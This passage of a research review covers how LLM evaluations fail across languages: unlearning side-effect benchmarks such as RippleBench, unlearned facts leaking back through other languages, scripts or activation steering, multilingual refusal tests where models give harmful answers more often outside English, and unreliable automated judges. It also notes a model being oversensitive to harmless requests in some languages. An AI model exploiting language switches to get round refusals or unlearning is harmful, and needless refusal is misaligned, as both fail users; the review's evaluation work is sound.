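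*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) gave five models a Wikipedia passage containing the answer to each question, so both the models and the grader had the information they needed. A trained classifier still found unsupported text in 18% to 60% of the Icelandic answers, depending on the model, compared with 1% to 7% of the English ones. The test measures whether a model sticks to a given text rather than whether it can recall facts, so these results do not contradict those for Sindhi.

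Some of the Icelandic gap may also come from the classifier. Thoresen and Smart warn that it may raise more false alarms in low-resource languages. They add that software tends to split words in these languages into more fragments, and each fragment is another chance for a false alarm. Even with a complete reference, then, a ranking of languages is fair only if the grader works equally well in each.

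## Measuring the side effects of removing knowledge from a model

Tests of side effects mostly avoid these grading problems because they use multiple-choice questions with set answers. Choosing the questions is harder. Removing knowledge of anthrax from a model changes numbers that the model also uses for other subjects, so it may get worse at questions about flu or vaccines. Rinberg and colleagues describe two kinds of loss. Some losses are unavoidable, because a model that keeps all the harmless background knowledge may be able to work out the dangerous part again. Others are accidental. For instance, an unlearning method may suppress a model's knowledge of two researchers only because their names often appear in the same texts.

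The choice of questions can matter even before anyone tests the model. Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, describe a common method called gradient difference, in which the training program minimises

−α₁ × error on the forget set + α₂ × error on the retain set

The forget set contains the knowledge to remove, and α₁ and α₂ are weights. The program makes the model worse on the forget set and keeps it accurate on the retain set, but the formula doesn't protect subjects that are in neither. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction (2026)* takes its retain set for training from Wikidata, so people and places without an entry there get no direct protection. It uses MMLU to look for side effects.

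### MMLU as a retain set

MMLU is an exam of roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. *Distinguishable Deletion (2026)* describes it as the retained dataset for WMDP, and *ICCU (2026)* pools all 57 subjects into one score to detect collateral damage. A pooled score can hide a large loss in one subject. If all subjects had the same number of questions and a model lost 30 percentage points in just one of them, the pooled score would fall by only about half a point. Reporting each subject separately would reveal such a loss, but not losses in subjects the exam leaves out.

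In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) examined how much of the exam depends on knowing a particular place or culture. They took 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and had at least three people label each one. By majority vote, 28% of the questions required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. North America accounted for 64.5% of the region labels and Europe for 20.4%. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels and African cultures for 1.1%. The subjects differ in size, so the share in the full exam may not be exactly 28%.

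Most of these questions are on subjects far from biology. They make up 68% of the humanities sample but only about 3% of the science, technology and mathematics sample, and none were in clinical knowledge. The Western skew therefore mainly weakens MMLU as a check on subjects such as history and politics. These figures do not show that the medical questions are skewed in the same way, though they could be, since a question about a disease found mainly in West Africa may count as culture-free if knowing biology is enough to answer it.

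### Editing tests based on Wikidata

Researchers first studied side effects in detail for model editing, which changes single facts instead of removing a whole body of knowledge. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "ripple effect" for the other facts that ought to change after an edit. For example, if Lionel Messi moves to a new football club, the league he plays in and the country he lives in may change too.

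The RippleEdits test contains about 5,000 edits based on Wikidata and checks facts up to two links away from each edit. Some questions test whether the model's other answers change to match the edit. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should also list Prince as that man's brother. Other questions check for damage, such as whether the model can still name Prince's sister and mother. The editing methods usually changed the target fact but often failed to update the facts that follow from it.

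For part of the test, Cohen and colleagues sorted Wikidata's subjects into ten groups by number of statements and sampled from each group, which gave thinly documented subjects a fair chance of selection. But the follow-up questions also come from Wikidata, so there is little to check about a village with only three statements. Another part of the test uses only subjects whose Wikipedia page was among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022. This restriction is reasonable because models often know nothing about obscure subjects and so have no existing belief to edit.

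Other tests based on Wikidata can also have a regional skew. According to *DLAMA (2023)*, one widely used collection of Wikidata facts favors Western countries because its builders matched the facts to summaries in the English Wikipedia.

### What RippleBench measures

Rinberg and colleagues use "ripple effect" more broadly, for any unintended change in related knowledge, whether or not logic requires it. RippleBench first appeared in December 2025, and the figures below come from a later revision. Its definition is

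ripple effect at distance x = average knowledge-delta over all concepts in the reference corpus at distance x from the target

The knowledge-delta is the accuracy a model loses on a concept. Plotting it against the concept's distance from the removal target shows how far the damage spreads. Engineers usually want a large loss near the target and almost none far away.

For the main version of the test, the team ran its pipeline on the biology part of WMDP, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the language model. The pipeline produced 584 starting topics, and the retrieval program found up to 1,000 semantic neighbours for each, which led to 352,961 different questions. Many articles are neighbours of several topics, so the same question can count at several distances, and the full table has about 2.7 million rows.

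The team tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The original model was accurate at every distance from the target. The altered models lost the most accuracy near the target, and nearly all recovered further away. The recovery was smooth for ELM, a method that trains a model to imitate one without knowledge of the field. Two other methods, gradient difference and TAR, caused large losses at every distance. Earlier evaluations of the same altered models with MMLU, a general exam, had reported only minimal losses, so sorting questions by distance revealed damage that the overall MMLU scores had not shown.

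Rinberg and colleagues conclude that all eight methods did noticeable damage far from the target. In their appendix, however, two of the methods, RR and PB&J, stayed close to the original model's accuracy far from the target.

The models also did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on RippleBench questions about the closest topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and think that unlearning mostly suppresses particular wordings. They rule out a fault in the questions because crowd workers did about equally well on RippleBench questions at all distances. But that check only compared RippleBench questions with one another. WMDP's questions may require more specialised knowledge than questions based on an encyclopedia article, which could explain part of the gap.

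The curves for ELM were nearly identical across the Llama 3, Mistral, Zephyr and Yi model families. The team describes testing a second method, RMU, on Llama and only one other model, and the other six methods on Llama alone. The claim that the curve depends more on the method than on the model is therefore well supported for ELM but not for most of the other methods. Every model also answered the same questions, so agreement between them is not evidence that the questions cover the field.

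### What the human checks covered

Sixty-one crowd workers gave more than 5,200 answers in four experiments. In one, they saw a topic and two of its neighbours and picked the closer neighbour. They agreed with the program 85% to 97% of the time when one neighbour was among the ten nearest and the other was far away. When both were far away, they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Small differences in rank are therefore not meaningful, though broad bands of distance are.

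Workers also matched article excerpts to the right topic 85% to 90% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When they named the topic of a question, the majority answer was right for 85% of the school-subject questions and 99.5% of the biology questions. The biology results cover only questions that a language model had classified as easy, because most workers could not have judged the specialised ones.

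These checks did not address a flaw in the answer key, where the correct answer is C for 44.1% of the questions and A for only 10.2%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the knowledge-delta, because the model answers the same questions before and after unlearning. That is true only if unlearning doesn't change the model's tendency to pick particular letters. If unlearning damaged a model so badly that it always picked the same letter, it would score 44% if that letter were C but only 10% if it were A.

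### How gaps in Wikipedia change the curve

A concept without a Wikipedia article doesn't count toward the average loss. Less relevant articles also rank higher in its absence, so the 50th article may already be off topic for the Hadza people, while the 400th is still close to influenza.

Suppose two fields each have 400 concepts related to a target, and unlearning lowers the model's accuracy on each concept by 20 percentage points but does no other damage. All 400 concepts in the first field have Wikipedia articles, but only 40 in the second do. The retrieval program ranks the relevant articles first and fills the remaining places with unrelated ones.

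| | Well-documented field | Thinly documented field |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged concepts | 400 | 400 |
| Damaged concepts with an article | 400 | 40 |
| True average loss | 20 points | 20 points |
| Average loss over the 400 nearest articles | 20 points | 2 points |

The damage is the same in both fields, but it looks ten times smaller in the second because 360 of the 400 articles are unrelated to the target. Someone who relied on the ranks would conclude that unlearning had barely affected that field.

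Articles can also be close to a topic in name only. The seven nearest neighbours of Agent Orange, the herbicide, include a music album, the blood orange and the colour orange. Unlearning is unlikely to affect what a model knows about blood oranges, so such neighbours make the average loss look smaller. This problem can occur even for well-documented subjects such as Agent Orange.

Claude's refusals create a different kind of gap. The team removed 5,852 rows, only 0.2% of the total, because Claude had refused to help. But Claude is more likely to refuse a question about anthrax weapons than one about database software, so the losses may be concentrated near the target. The ten nearest ranks contain about 27,000 rows, and if all the refusals were there, more than a fifth of those rows would be missing. Rinberg and colleagues don't report how the refusals were distributed. The missing questions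 would probably be about the most hazardous facts, which unlearning should suppress most, so their absence could make unlearning look less thorough than it is.

### Cosine similarity instead of rank

Rinberg and colleagues partly deal with the problem of density by using cosine similarity as their main measure of distance and moving the results by rank to an appendix. For the lists of numbers a and b that represent two articles,

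cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |a| and |b| are the geometric lengths of the lists when treated as vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, and it doesn't depend on how many other articles exist. In the example, if a similarity cut-off separates the relevant articles from the unrelated ones, the average loss above the cut-off is 20 points in both fields, which is correct.

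The test's estimate of a 20-point loss in the second field is correct only because the model lost as much on the concepts without an article as on the documented ones. If it had lost 40 points on those 360 concepts, perhaps because it had learned them less firmly, the true average loss in the field would be 38 points, but the test would still give 20. Changing the measure of distance cannot correct this error, because the program has no questions about those concepts.

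Cosine similarity can also reduce the influence of thinly documented fields. When distance is measured by rank, each starting topic supplies one article at every distance. If analysts pool all articles above a similarity cut-off, the first field supplies 400 and the second only 40, so the second gets 9% of the weight even though it contains half of the damaged concepts. Averaging within each field before combining the fields' averages would avoid this.

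The team prefers cosine similarity partly because it considers the values comparable across topics. This is plausible, but the crowd workers judged neighbours grouped by rank, so their answers don't show whether a similarity of 0.8 means the same for influenza as for the Hadza. The software may also misplace an article of one or two sentences because it has too little text to work with.

*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing (2024)* argues that the side effects of editing depend mainly on how close concepts are inside the model, which can differ from how closely people consider them related. Editing could therefore do more damage to a model's knowledge of a concept that is far from the edited one in Wikipedia than to its knowledge of a nearby concept.

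### Whether neglected regions suffer more damage

Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia's coverage is uneven and Western-centric, and that the neighbours they take from it inherit this bias. They show that the measured loss varies with distance and method, but not how better coverage of, say, African medicine would change it. No published study appears to have measured the effect of this bias on any test of unlearning.

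The closest evidence comes from model editing. Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, changed a fact about one person, such as their citizenship, and measured whether models became less sure of true facts about other people. Their measure compares the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong one:

change in confidence = (P(correct) − P(wrong)) after the edit − (P(correct) − P(wrong)) before it

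A negative result means the edit did damage. Using a method called MEND to edit a person's citizenship in the model GPT-J to an African or Asian country made the model less confident about the citizenship of Black people from Africa and East Asian people from Asia. It retained its knowledge of North Americans' citizenship better.

Other methods gave different results. Simple fine-tuning did the most damage to facts about people from North America and Europe. A third method, MEMIT, which the team tried on five models, did the most damage to facts about people from the Middle East, East Asia and Western Europe. The paper's summary emphasises damage to knowledge about Asian and African people, but the detailed results do not show consistently greater damage for the regions that Wikipedia covers poorly.

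The study probably missed some of that disadvantage. Halevy and colleagues found the people through Wikidata, so the study has no results for people without an entry there. The people in the collection that supplied the edits are mostly white men, although the team chose a more varied group for the follow-up questions. All the tests were in English.

### Does unlearning in English carry over?

Removing a fact in English may leave it accessible in another language. To test this, researchers usually teach a model invented facts, make it forget some of them and then ask about those in several languages. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) did this in five languages with facts about 200 invented authors, removing 1% of them at a time. The table shows results for the model Qwen2.5-7B when questioned in the language in which it had learned the facts. Scores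 run from 0 to 100.

| Language of learning and questions | Score before unlearning | Drop after unlearning in English | Drop after unlearning in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 90 | 90 |
| German | 90 | 41 | 86 |
| Turkish | 99 | 55 | 95 |
| Russian | 95 | 10 | 90 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | 77 |

Unlearning in English removed more than half of what the model had learned in Turkish but nothing it had learned in Chinese. Xiang and colleagues found that transfer was strongest between languages that share a script and family. In this table, script seems to matter more than family, though five languages are too few to be sure. Turkish uses the Latin alphabet but is unrelated to English, while Russian is related to English but uses another script.

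The forgotten facts were often still in the model. Shifting the model's internal values in a single direction while it answered recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in another model, Gemma. Lower accuracy on a side-effect test may therefore also mean that a model still has the knowledge but has stopped giving it as an answer.

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, extended this kind of test to 174 combinations of language and script. They compared each altered model with one that had never learned the facts:

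removal = (P before − P after) ÷ (P before − P never learned)

Removal is measured using the probability the model gives to the correct answer. With RMU, removal was complete in the language used for unlearning but averaged only 63.5% when both question and answer were in another language. Only 18% of the other languages reached 90% removal. With gradient difference, removal in other languages averaged 110.5%, which means the model was less likely to give the correct answer than one that had never learned it.

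These percentages often refer to small amounts of knowledge. Training in one language raised the probability of a correct answer by 0.82 in that language, but by only 0.09 when both question and answer were in another language. Still, some of the leaks were large. After the team removed a fact using Hindi questions in Latin letters, the model assigned the correct answer a probability of 0.955 when asked the same question in the usual Hindi script, compared with 0.984 before.

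Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues conclude that forgetting mostly stays in the language of unlearning, but their figures include large exceptions. Unlearning in English cut the probability of the removed answers in Russian to 38% of its earlier value, and unlearning in Russian cut the probability in English to 20%. They had taught the model the facts in all ten languages of the study, which may be one reason the effect on Russian was larger than in Xiang and colleagues' experiment. When they trained the model in English to avoid national stereotypes, it gave fewer stereotyped answers in all ten languages, so general habits may transfer between languages more easily than individual facts.

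Most of these experiments remove only a few facts, while unlearning for safety targets whole fields. *Knowledge Beyond Language (2026)* found that more of the target knowledge persisted across languages as the forget set grew. On its measure, persistence was between 0.05 and 0.18 for the smallest set and reached 0.44 for the larger ones. Results from small sets may therefore overstate how well unlearning in English carries over to other languages.

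### What English-only tests of side effects miss

Unlearning in one language can also damage knowledge in others. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues performed unlearning in each of ten languages and measured how much perplexity rose on ordinary web text. In four of the ten cases, the largest rise was in a language other than the one used for unlearning. Unlearning in English raised perplexity by 0.55 on average and by 0.71 in Indonesian, the most affected language. That difference is small, and a rise of 0.7 may mean more in one language than in another because their starting values differ. But testing only in English would have missed the largest rise.

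Testing in English can also exaggerate the damage. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) taught two models the details of 40 invented people in five languages, then unlearned some of them in English only. One of the models, Qwen2, began to answer almost every question in Chinese. On English questions, it scored 0% both on the facts it should have forgotten and on those it should have kept. In Chinese, it still scored 64% on the facts it should have forgotten and 86% on those it should have kept. Someone testing only in English would have concluded that unlearning had removed everything, when the model had mainly lost the ability to answer in the right language. The other model, Llama 2, did not have this problem.

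A year later, in *μ²-Bench*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 12 languages and kept four of them out of both training and unlearning in each experiment. They again found that unlearning can make models mix languages in their answers. They tuned every method to keep at least 90% of the model's original score on the facts it should remember, but applied this limit only to the languages used in training. A method could therefore meet the limit and still do more damage in the other four languages.

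Skow and colleagues found that unlearning in every language did more damage to facts the model should have kept and to its ability to write in several languages. They propose unlearning in a few well-chosen languages instead. In their tests with invented authors, this left 7.8% to 27.3% less knowledge in the remaining languages than the average choice of languages did.

Even these multilingual tests mostly cover the same facts in every language, because the teams translated the questions. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models (2026)* uses a translated version of MMLU, in which chemistry represents hazardous knowledge and subjects such as history and law represent the knowledge to keep. A Swahili translation of an American law question tests whether the model can still answer it in Swahili, but not whether it still knows Kenyan law. If unlearning damaged knowledge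 that the model had learned only from Swahili texts, neither the English exam nor its translation would be likely to reveal the damage.

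## Languages and countries missing from tests of harmful answers

Most multilingual tests of refusal use a translated list of harmful requests, usually written in English. Researchers can use these tests to check whether a model that declines a request in English also declines it in Bengali, but not to find harms missing from the original list.

### What translated requests can and cannot measure

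MultiJail, a typical test of this kind, contains 315 harmful requests, each in English and nine other languages. XSafety is larger, with 28,000 items in ten languages, and its source material was mainly Chinese. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), XSafety's builders went through the Chinese material by hand and removed sentences tied to Chinese culture so that the test would suit every language equally. This makes comparisons between languages fairer, but it also means the builders deliberately removed local harms.

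Translation is a good way to find out whether a model refuses less often in another language, because the requests stay the same. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79% of requests in low-resource languages, those with little digital text, and to less than 15% in high-resource languages.

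Tests translated from English tend to miss harms that have no English counterpart. Many tenants in South Korea pay their landlord a large lump-sum deposit, called jeonse, and some fraudsters specialise in stealing it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *XL-SafetyBench* that translating general English requests would never lead a tester to this crime. Lemofouet and colleagues mention a case in Hausa, a West African language, in which a model described toxic local products as safe for people. Local slurs, blasphemy laws and ethnic conflicts are just as unlikely to appear on a list written for American users.

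Some translated requests make little sense outside the United States. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), native speakers looked at 30 MultiJail requests that had perfect translations but were unusually hard for models to handle safely in the new language. Twelve had a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to the FBI, Social Security numbers or an American racial slur.

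A translator can also change the request by mistake. One translation of "hot-wire a car" in MultiJail became a question about warming a car, which is harmless to answer. Native speakers rated all 945 of the test's Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and found notable problems or worse in 11% of them. Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate harmful requests for *LinguaSafe* and found errors in 71% of a Bengali sample and 36% of a Malay one. Further rounds of checking and rewriting reduced the rates to 12% and 3%. Better translation makes comparisons with English more reliable, but it doesn't expand the range of harms tested.

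For *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) still translated from English, but they started with new scenarios set in particular African countries. They drew up ten categories of harm with help from two experts on AI governance in Africa, and had the model Grok 3 write the scenarios. Native speakers judged whether the scenarios were realistic, and later corrected machine translations of the requests into ten African languages. A test made this way can include local institutions and tensions, but it may still miss harms that depend on a particular Yoruba or Amharic word, because the first draft was in English.

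### How little research covers other languages

A 2025 survey of nearly 300 safety publications from computational linguistics conferences found that most dealt only with English. Choi and colleagues cite it for the claim that over 90% of the literature ignores other languages, but the survey's yearly counts suggest a smaller share. For 2024 it counted 118 papers on English alone and 35 on other languages or several languages, so about 77% were only about English. In 2020 the counts were 6 and 1. The gap grew from 5 papers to 83, mainly because the whole field grew. The share of papers covering other languages varied between 14% and 27% from 2020 to 2024, with no clear trend.

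In a 2026 review, Lemofouet and colleagues narrowed about 1,500 records to 50 studies and found that translation was still the main way to make a test. They list at least eight safety tests for particular parts of Asia but only three for African languages. One of the three, Uhura, mainly tests truthfulness.

The count of three is probably too low, because it covered only studies written in English and relied on a language model for part of the screening. Azime and colleagues mention another test, TukaBench, and have since added their own. They also note that earlier tests for African languages typically have only a few hundred items per language.

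*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu) reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, 27 of them on safety, and concluded that such benchmarks often miss linguistic variation and culturally specific harm. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) lists dataset availability and evaluation biases among the field's main problems.

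Even a test that includes a language may cover it badly. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 21 safety resources for Hausa, Swahili and French. They found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content for Hausa or Swahili. A developer could therefore truthfully report a safety score for Swahili without testing how a model responds to a suicidal user who writes the way Swahili speakers do.

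### Unsafe answers in different languages

LinguaSafe has 45,000 items in 12 languages. Some are translated, some are adapted to local conditions, and others come from local websites and native speakers. Ning and colleagues gave nine models a vulnerability score in each language, where lower is safer. Averaged over the nine models, their published scores are 24.9 for English and 32.7 for Bengali, which they class as low-resource. But Malay, another low-resource language, averages 27.9, while Chinese, a high-resource language, averages 29.1. The amount of text in a language is evidently a poor guide to how safely models behave in it.

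The paper overstates its results when it describes most models as performing significantly better in English than in other languages. English had the best score for four of the nine models and the second best for two. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, had better scores in nine of the other eleven languages than in English.

These scores also measure more than refusal, because they combine the rate of unsafe answers with results from multiple-choice questions about whether a text is harmful. A model can score well and still be too cautious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored better in Arabic and Thai than in English, but it was also highly oversensitive in those languages, meaning it tended to treat harmless requests as risky. Because the local material differs between languages, a higher score may reflect harder items rather than a less safe model.

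Zhang and colleagues avoided that last problem by using the same 315 MultiJail requests in all ten languages. They tested 61 configurations, which were 16 models at various settings, and asked each one every request ten times. From the resulting 1.9 million answers they estimated separate effects for the model, the request and the language:

chance of a safe answer = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

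The function σ turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γ is the added difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is any further difficulty of that request in that language. α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. If several models do badly on the same few requests in Thai, τ is higher for those requests. If one model does worse than the others on Thai requests in general, its δ for Thai is lower.

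After allowing for the general effect of each language, requests that were harder than in English were most common in the languages with the least text. They made up 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although bad translations accounted for some of the most extreme cases.

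The team also found strong evidence that models are not always safest in English. Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English. The Grok models gave unsafe answers in 22.0% of cases in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models more often followed the expected pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

Of the 22 configurations that did worst in English, 16 are Grok models at different settings, so the 22 are not independent cases. Four more are DeepSeek configurations, which gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time overall, so the differences between languages must be small for them. When the team repeated the analysis with XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but this group had eight new GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. The reversal therefore seems real, though which models show it depends partly on the test.

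### Requests about particular countries

XL-SafetyBench has 5,500 cases, 550 for each of ten countries, written in the country's main language. The model should refuse 450 of the cases for each country. Half of the kinds of harm, such as phishing, are the same everywhere, and half are specific to the country. Language models with web search proposed the local harms and wrote the requests, and two native speakers per country chose which to keep.

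The table gives the lowest and highest rates of harmful answers for seven of the ten large models that Choi and colleagues tested. The rates include answers that gave only partial or indirect help.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Average of ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.4% (US, Indonesia) | 9.1% (UAE) | 2.8% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 1.8% (India) | 21.1% (UAE) | 5.9% |
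| Qwen3.5-397B | 7.1% (US) | 40.4% (UAE) | 18.1% |
| Grok-4.20 | 3.1% (US) | 48.2% (Spain) | 30.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% (US) | 78.4% (UAE) | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.8% (Türkiye) | 63.8% (UAE) | 47.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 96.7% (Indonesia) | 100% (Japan) | 98.8% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate of harmful answers stayed below 10% everywhere, so a model can refuse reliably in many languages and about local harms. Mistral Large 3's rate varied even less in relative terms, but only because the model nearly always gave a harmful answer, so a small gap between languages is a good sign only if the rates are low.

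None of these figures estimates the rate in ordinary use. The team kept only requests that had already drawn a harmful answer from another model, which pushes the rates up and may affect some models more than others. Averaged over the ten models, the rate was 34.5% for the United States and 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates, but each country had its own requests. Models may refuse less reliably in Arabic, or the Emirati requests may have been harder. The published country rates also combine the shared harms with the local ones, so they do not show whether models do worse on harms that an English list would lack.

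The remaining 100 cases per country are everyday requests with a local taboo hidden among the details, such as a plan to give someone in France chrysanthemums, which are associated with death there. Refusing would be unhelpful, so the test counts how often a model points out the problem. The ten models did so in 69.5% of the American cases, 38.5% of the Turkish ones and 37.7% of the Indian ones. When the team asked about the same taboos directly, the models recognised 83.2% overall, compared with 49.9% in the everyday requests. The models often failed to use knowledge they had, which a quiz about customs would not have revealed.

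Residents of a country can also look for local harms. In November and December 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a red-teaming challenge, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. According to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, over 350 participants from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages. Participants in the challenge, which focused on the Asia-Pacific, could test for prejudices they knew from home, many of which an English list would probably not contain. The announced figures cover people and models but not newly discovered harms, so they are better evidence that the method is practical than of how much English lists leave out.

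### Refusing or failing to understand

If a model answers a harmful request in Twi, a language of Ghana, with nonsense, a simple test will count the reply as safe because it helps no one do harm. But the model could start giving harmful answers as soon as its Twi improves, and until then it is useless for harmless requests in Twi too.

Choi and colleagues counted irrelevant and incoherent replies separately from refusals. The ten large models almost never gave such replies, so Claude's low rates of harmful answers reflect refusal. Of the 27 models that developers had built for particular countries, seven gave harmful answers less than 35% of the time, but four of those seven gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than refusals. The French model CroissantLLM gave harmful answers only 8.0% of the time, but it scored close to chance on a general knowledge exam.

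Across the local models, the correlation between harmful answers and irrelevant ones was −0.81, partly because a reply cannot be both.

Azime and colleagues used a language model to grade 2,500 replies from each of several models on how well they handled the risk and on the quality of their language. Every request had the same local content in an African language and in English, so differences between the two columns cannot come from different subjects. Scores are out of 100.

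| Model | Risk handling, African languages | Risk handling, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna was nearly as safe in the African languages as in English. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, could hardly write in them. Azime and colleagues found that replies from weaker models were often unhelpful to a wrongdoer only because they were broken or incomplete, and warned that counting these replies as refusals would overstate the models' safety.

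Misunderstood requests do not explain why Grok was safer outside English. Zhang and colleagues used another model to check for signs that Grok had misunderstood a request, and found them in only 2.2% of cases. After correcting for these cases, they still found that the rate of unsafe answers was 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in each of the low-resource languages.

Garbled replies are a serious obstacle in research on small models, so Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked at what happens inside the model before it writes anything. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For each language they took the model's average internal state after harmful requests and subtracted its average state after harmless ones. In English,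 earlier research has linked this difference to refusal. They then calculated how much of the English difference also appeared in the other language:

retained signal = (E · L) ÷ (E · E) × 100%

E is the English difference and L is the difference for the other language. Both are lists of numbers, and the dot means the same as in the formula for cosine similarity. If the model separated harmful from harmless requests exactly the same way in both languages, the result would be 100%.

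In Oppong and colleagues' main results, the retained signal was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and in several it was negative. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, with about 27%. Other researchers have found that languages share a refusal direction, but they studied languages in which the models had received safety training. Oppong and colleagues say that models of this size have received no such training in African languages.

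They also compared literal translations with versions that native speakers had rewritten for local culture. The rewritten requests had a slightly weaker signal in 10 of the 12 combinations, but the two versions never differed by more than about 3.2 percentage points. In these models, switching to an African language mattered far more than adding local detail. This does not show that local harms are unimportant, because most of the rewritten requests came from an English dataset and kept its harmful intent, so the comparison could not include a harm that the dataset lacked.

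The evidence about the models' behaviour is weaker. The average probability that a model would begin a standard refusal phrase was about 1%, and Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models failed to start a refusal in over 98.8% of cases. But this measure doesn't count refusals in other words, and a model that produces nonsense also scores as not refusing. The team acknowledges that the models' poor language skills may have lowered the refusal probability. Incomprehension doesn't explain every case, though, because in one example a Mistral model complied with a harmful request in fluent, correct Swahili.

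### How reliable automated judges are by language

People cannot read every answer in studies of this size, so most teams have a language model decide which ones are harmful. The measured rate then depends on the judge as well as on the model under test:

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

A judge's mistakes can make a model look more or less safe in one language than in another, even when it gives harmful answers equally often in both. In an invented example, a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time in both English and Telugu, which is spoken in southern India. In English, the judge catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 10.4%. If the judge catches only 70% of the harmful answers in Telugu and still wrongly flags 1% of the harmless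 ones, the measured rate there is 7.9%. If it catches 95% but wrongly flags 10%, the measured rate is 18.5%.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute led an exercise partly to find out how large the problem is. Its partners were public bodies from Japan, South Korea, Kenya, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, France and the European Union. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the partners produced 6,000 new translated prompts in ten languages and tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The languages ranged from English and French to Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu.

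The automated judges differed substantially from human experts in several languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, reports that the gaps were largest in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has far more digital text than Telugu, so testers cannot assume that a judge is reliable in a language just because that language is well represented online. The institutes were mainly trying to develop a common testing method, and the exercise is better evidence about the judges than about the safety of current models.

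Other teams report better agreement, but they checked few answers in each language. Choi and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.2, with human graders on 700 answers from seven countries, and the two agreed in 82.9% of cases (a kappa of 0.66). They did not make this comparison for France, Indonesia or Türkiye.

Zhang and colleagues used the same judge and found stronger agreement with two human graders, with kappas of 0.80 to 0.83 on 300 answers across ten languages. The average kappa for English alone was 0.959, so agreement was probably lower in the other languages. Each language had only 30 answers, and the graders read six of the languages through Google Translate. If Google Translate and the judge misread a phrase in the same way, the error would count as agreement.

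Simpler tools can be worse at detecting refusals. Azime and colleagues tried an existing multilingual refusal detector that had not been trained on African languages. It scored below 70 out of 100, even in English, partly because it could read only short texts. Their own detector scored above 90, but they trained it on AfriGuard data, and it may do less well on replies unlike those it was trained on.

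## Hazardous knowledge that reference texts do not contain

A model may refuse a dangerous request that it could answer, so developers test hazardous knowledge separately from refusals. Published facts are the easiest to test because the publication supplies the answer. Laboratory work also depends on knowledge that rarely appears in print, such as what healthy cells look like or why a standard procedure keeps failing. Biologists call this tacit knowledge, though they define it in different ways. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) distinguishes its physical side, which people learn by doing. An expert can often explain why an experiment failed, but a written answer can't give someone steady hands.

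### How experts wrote WMDP

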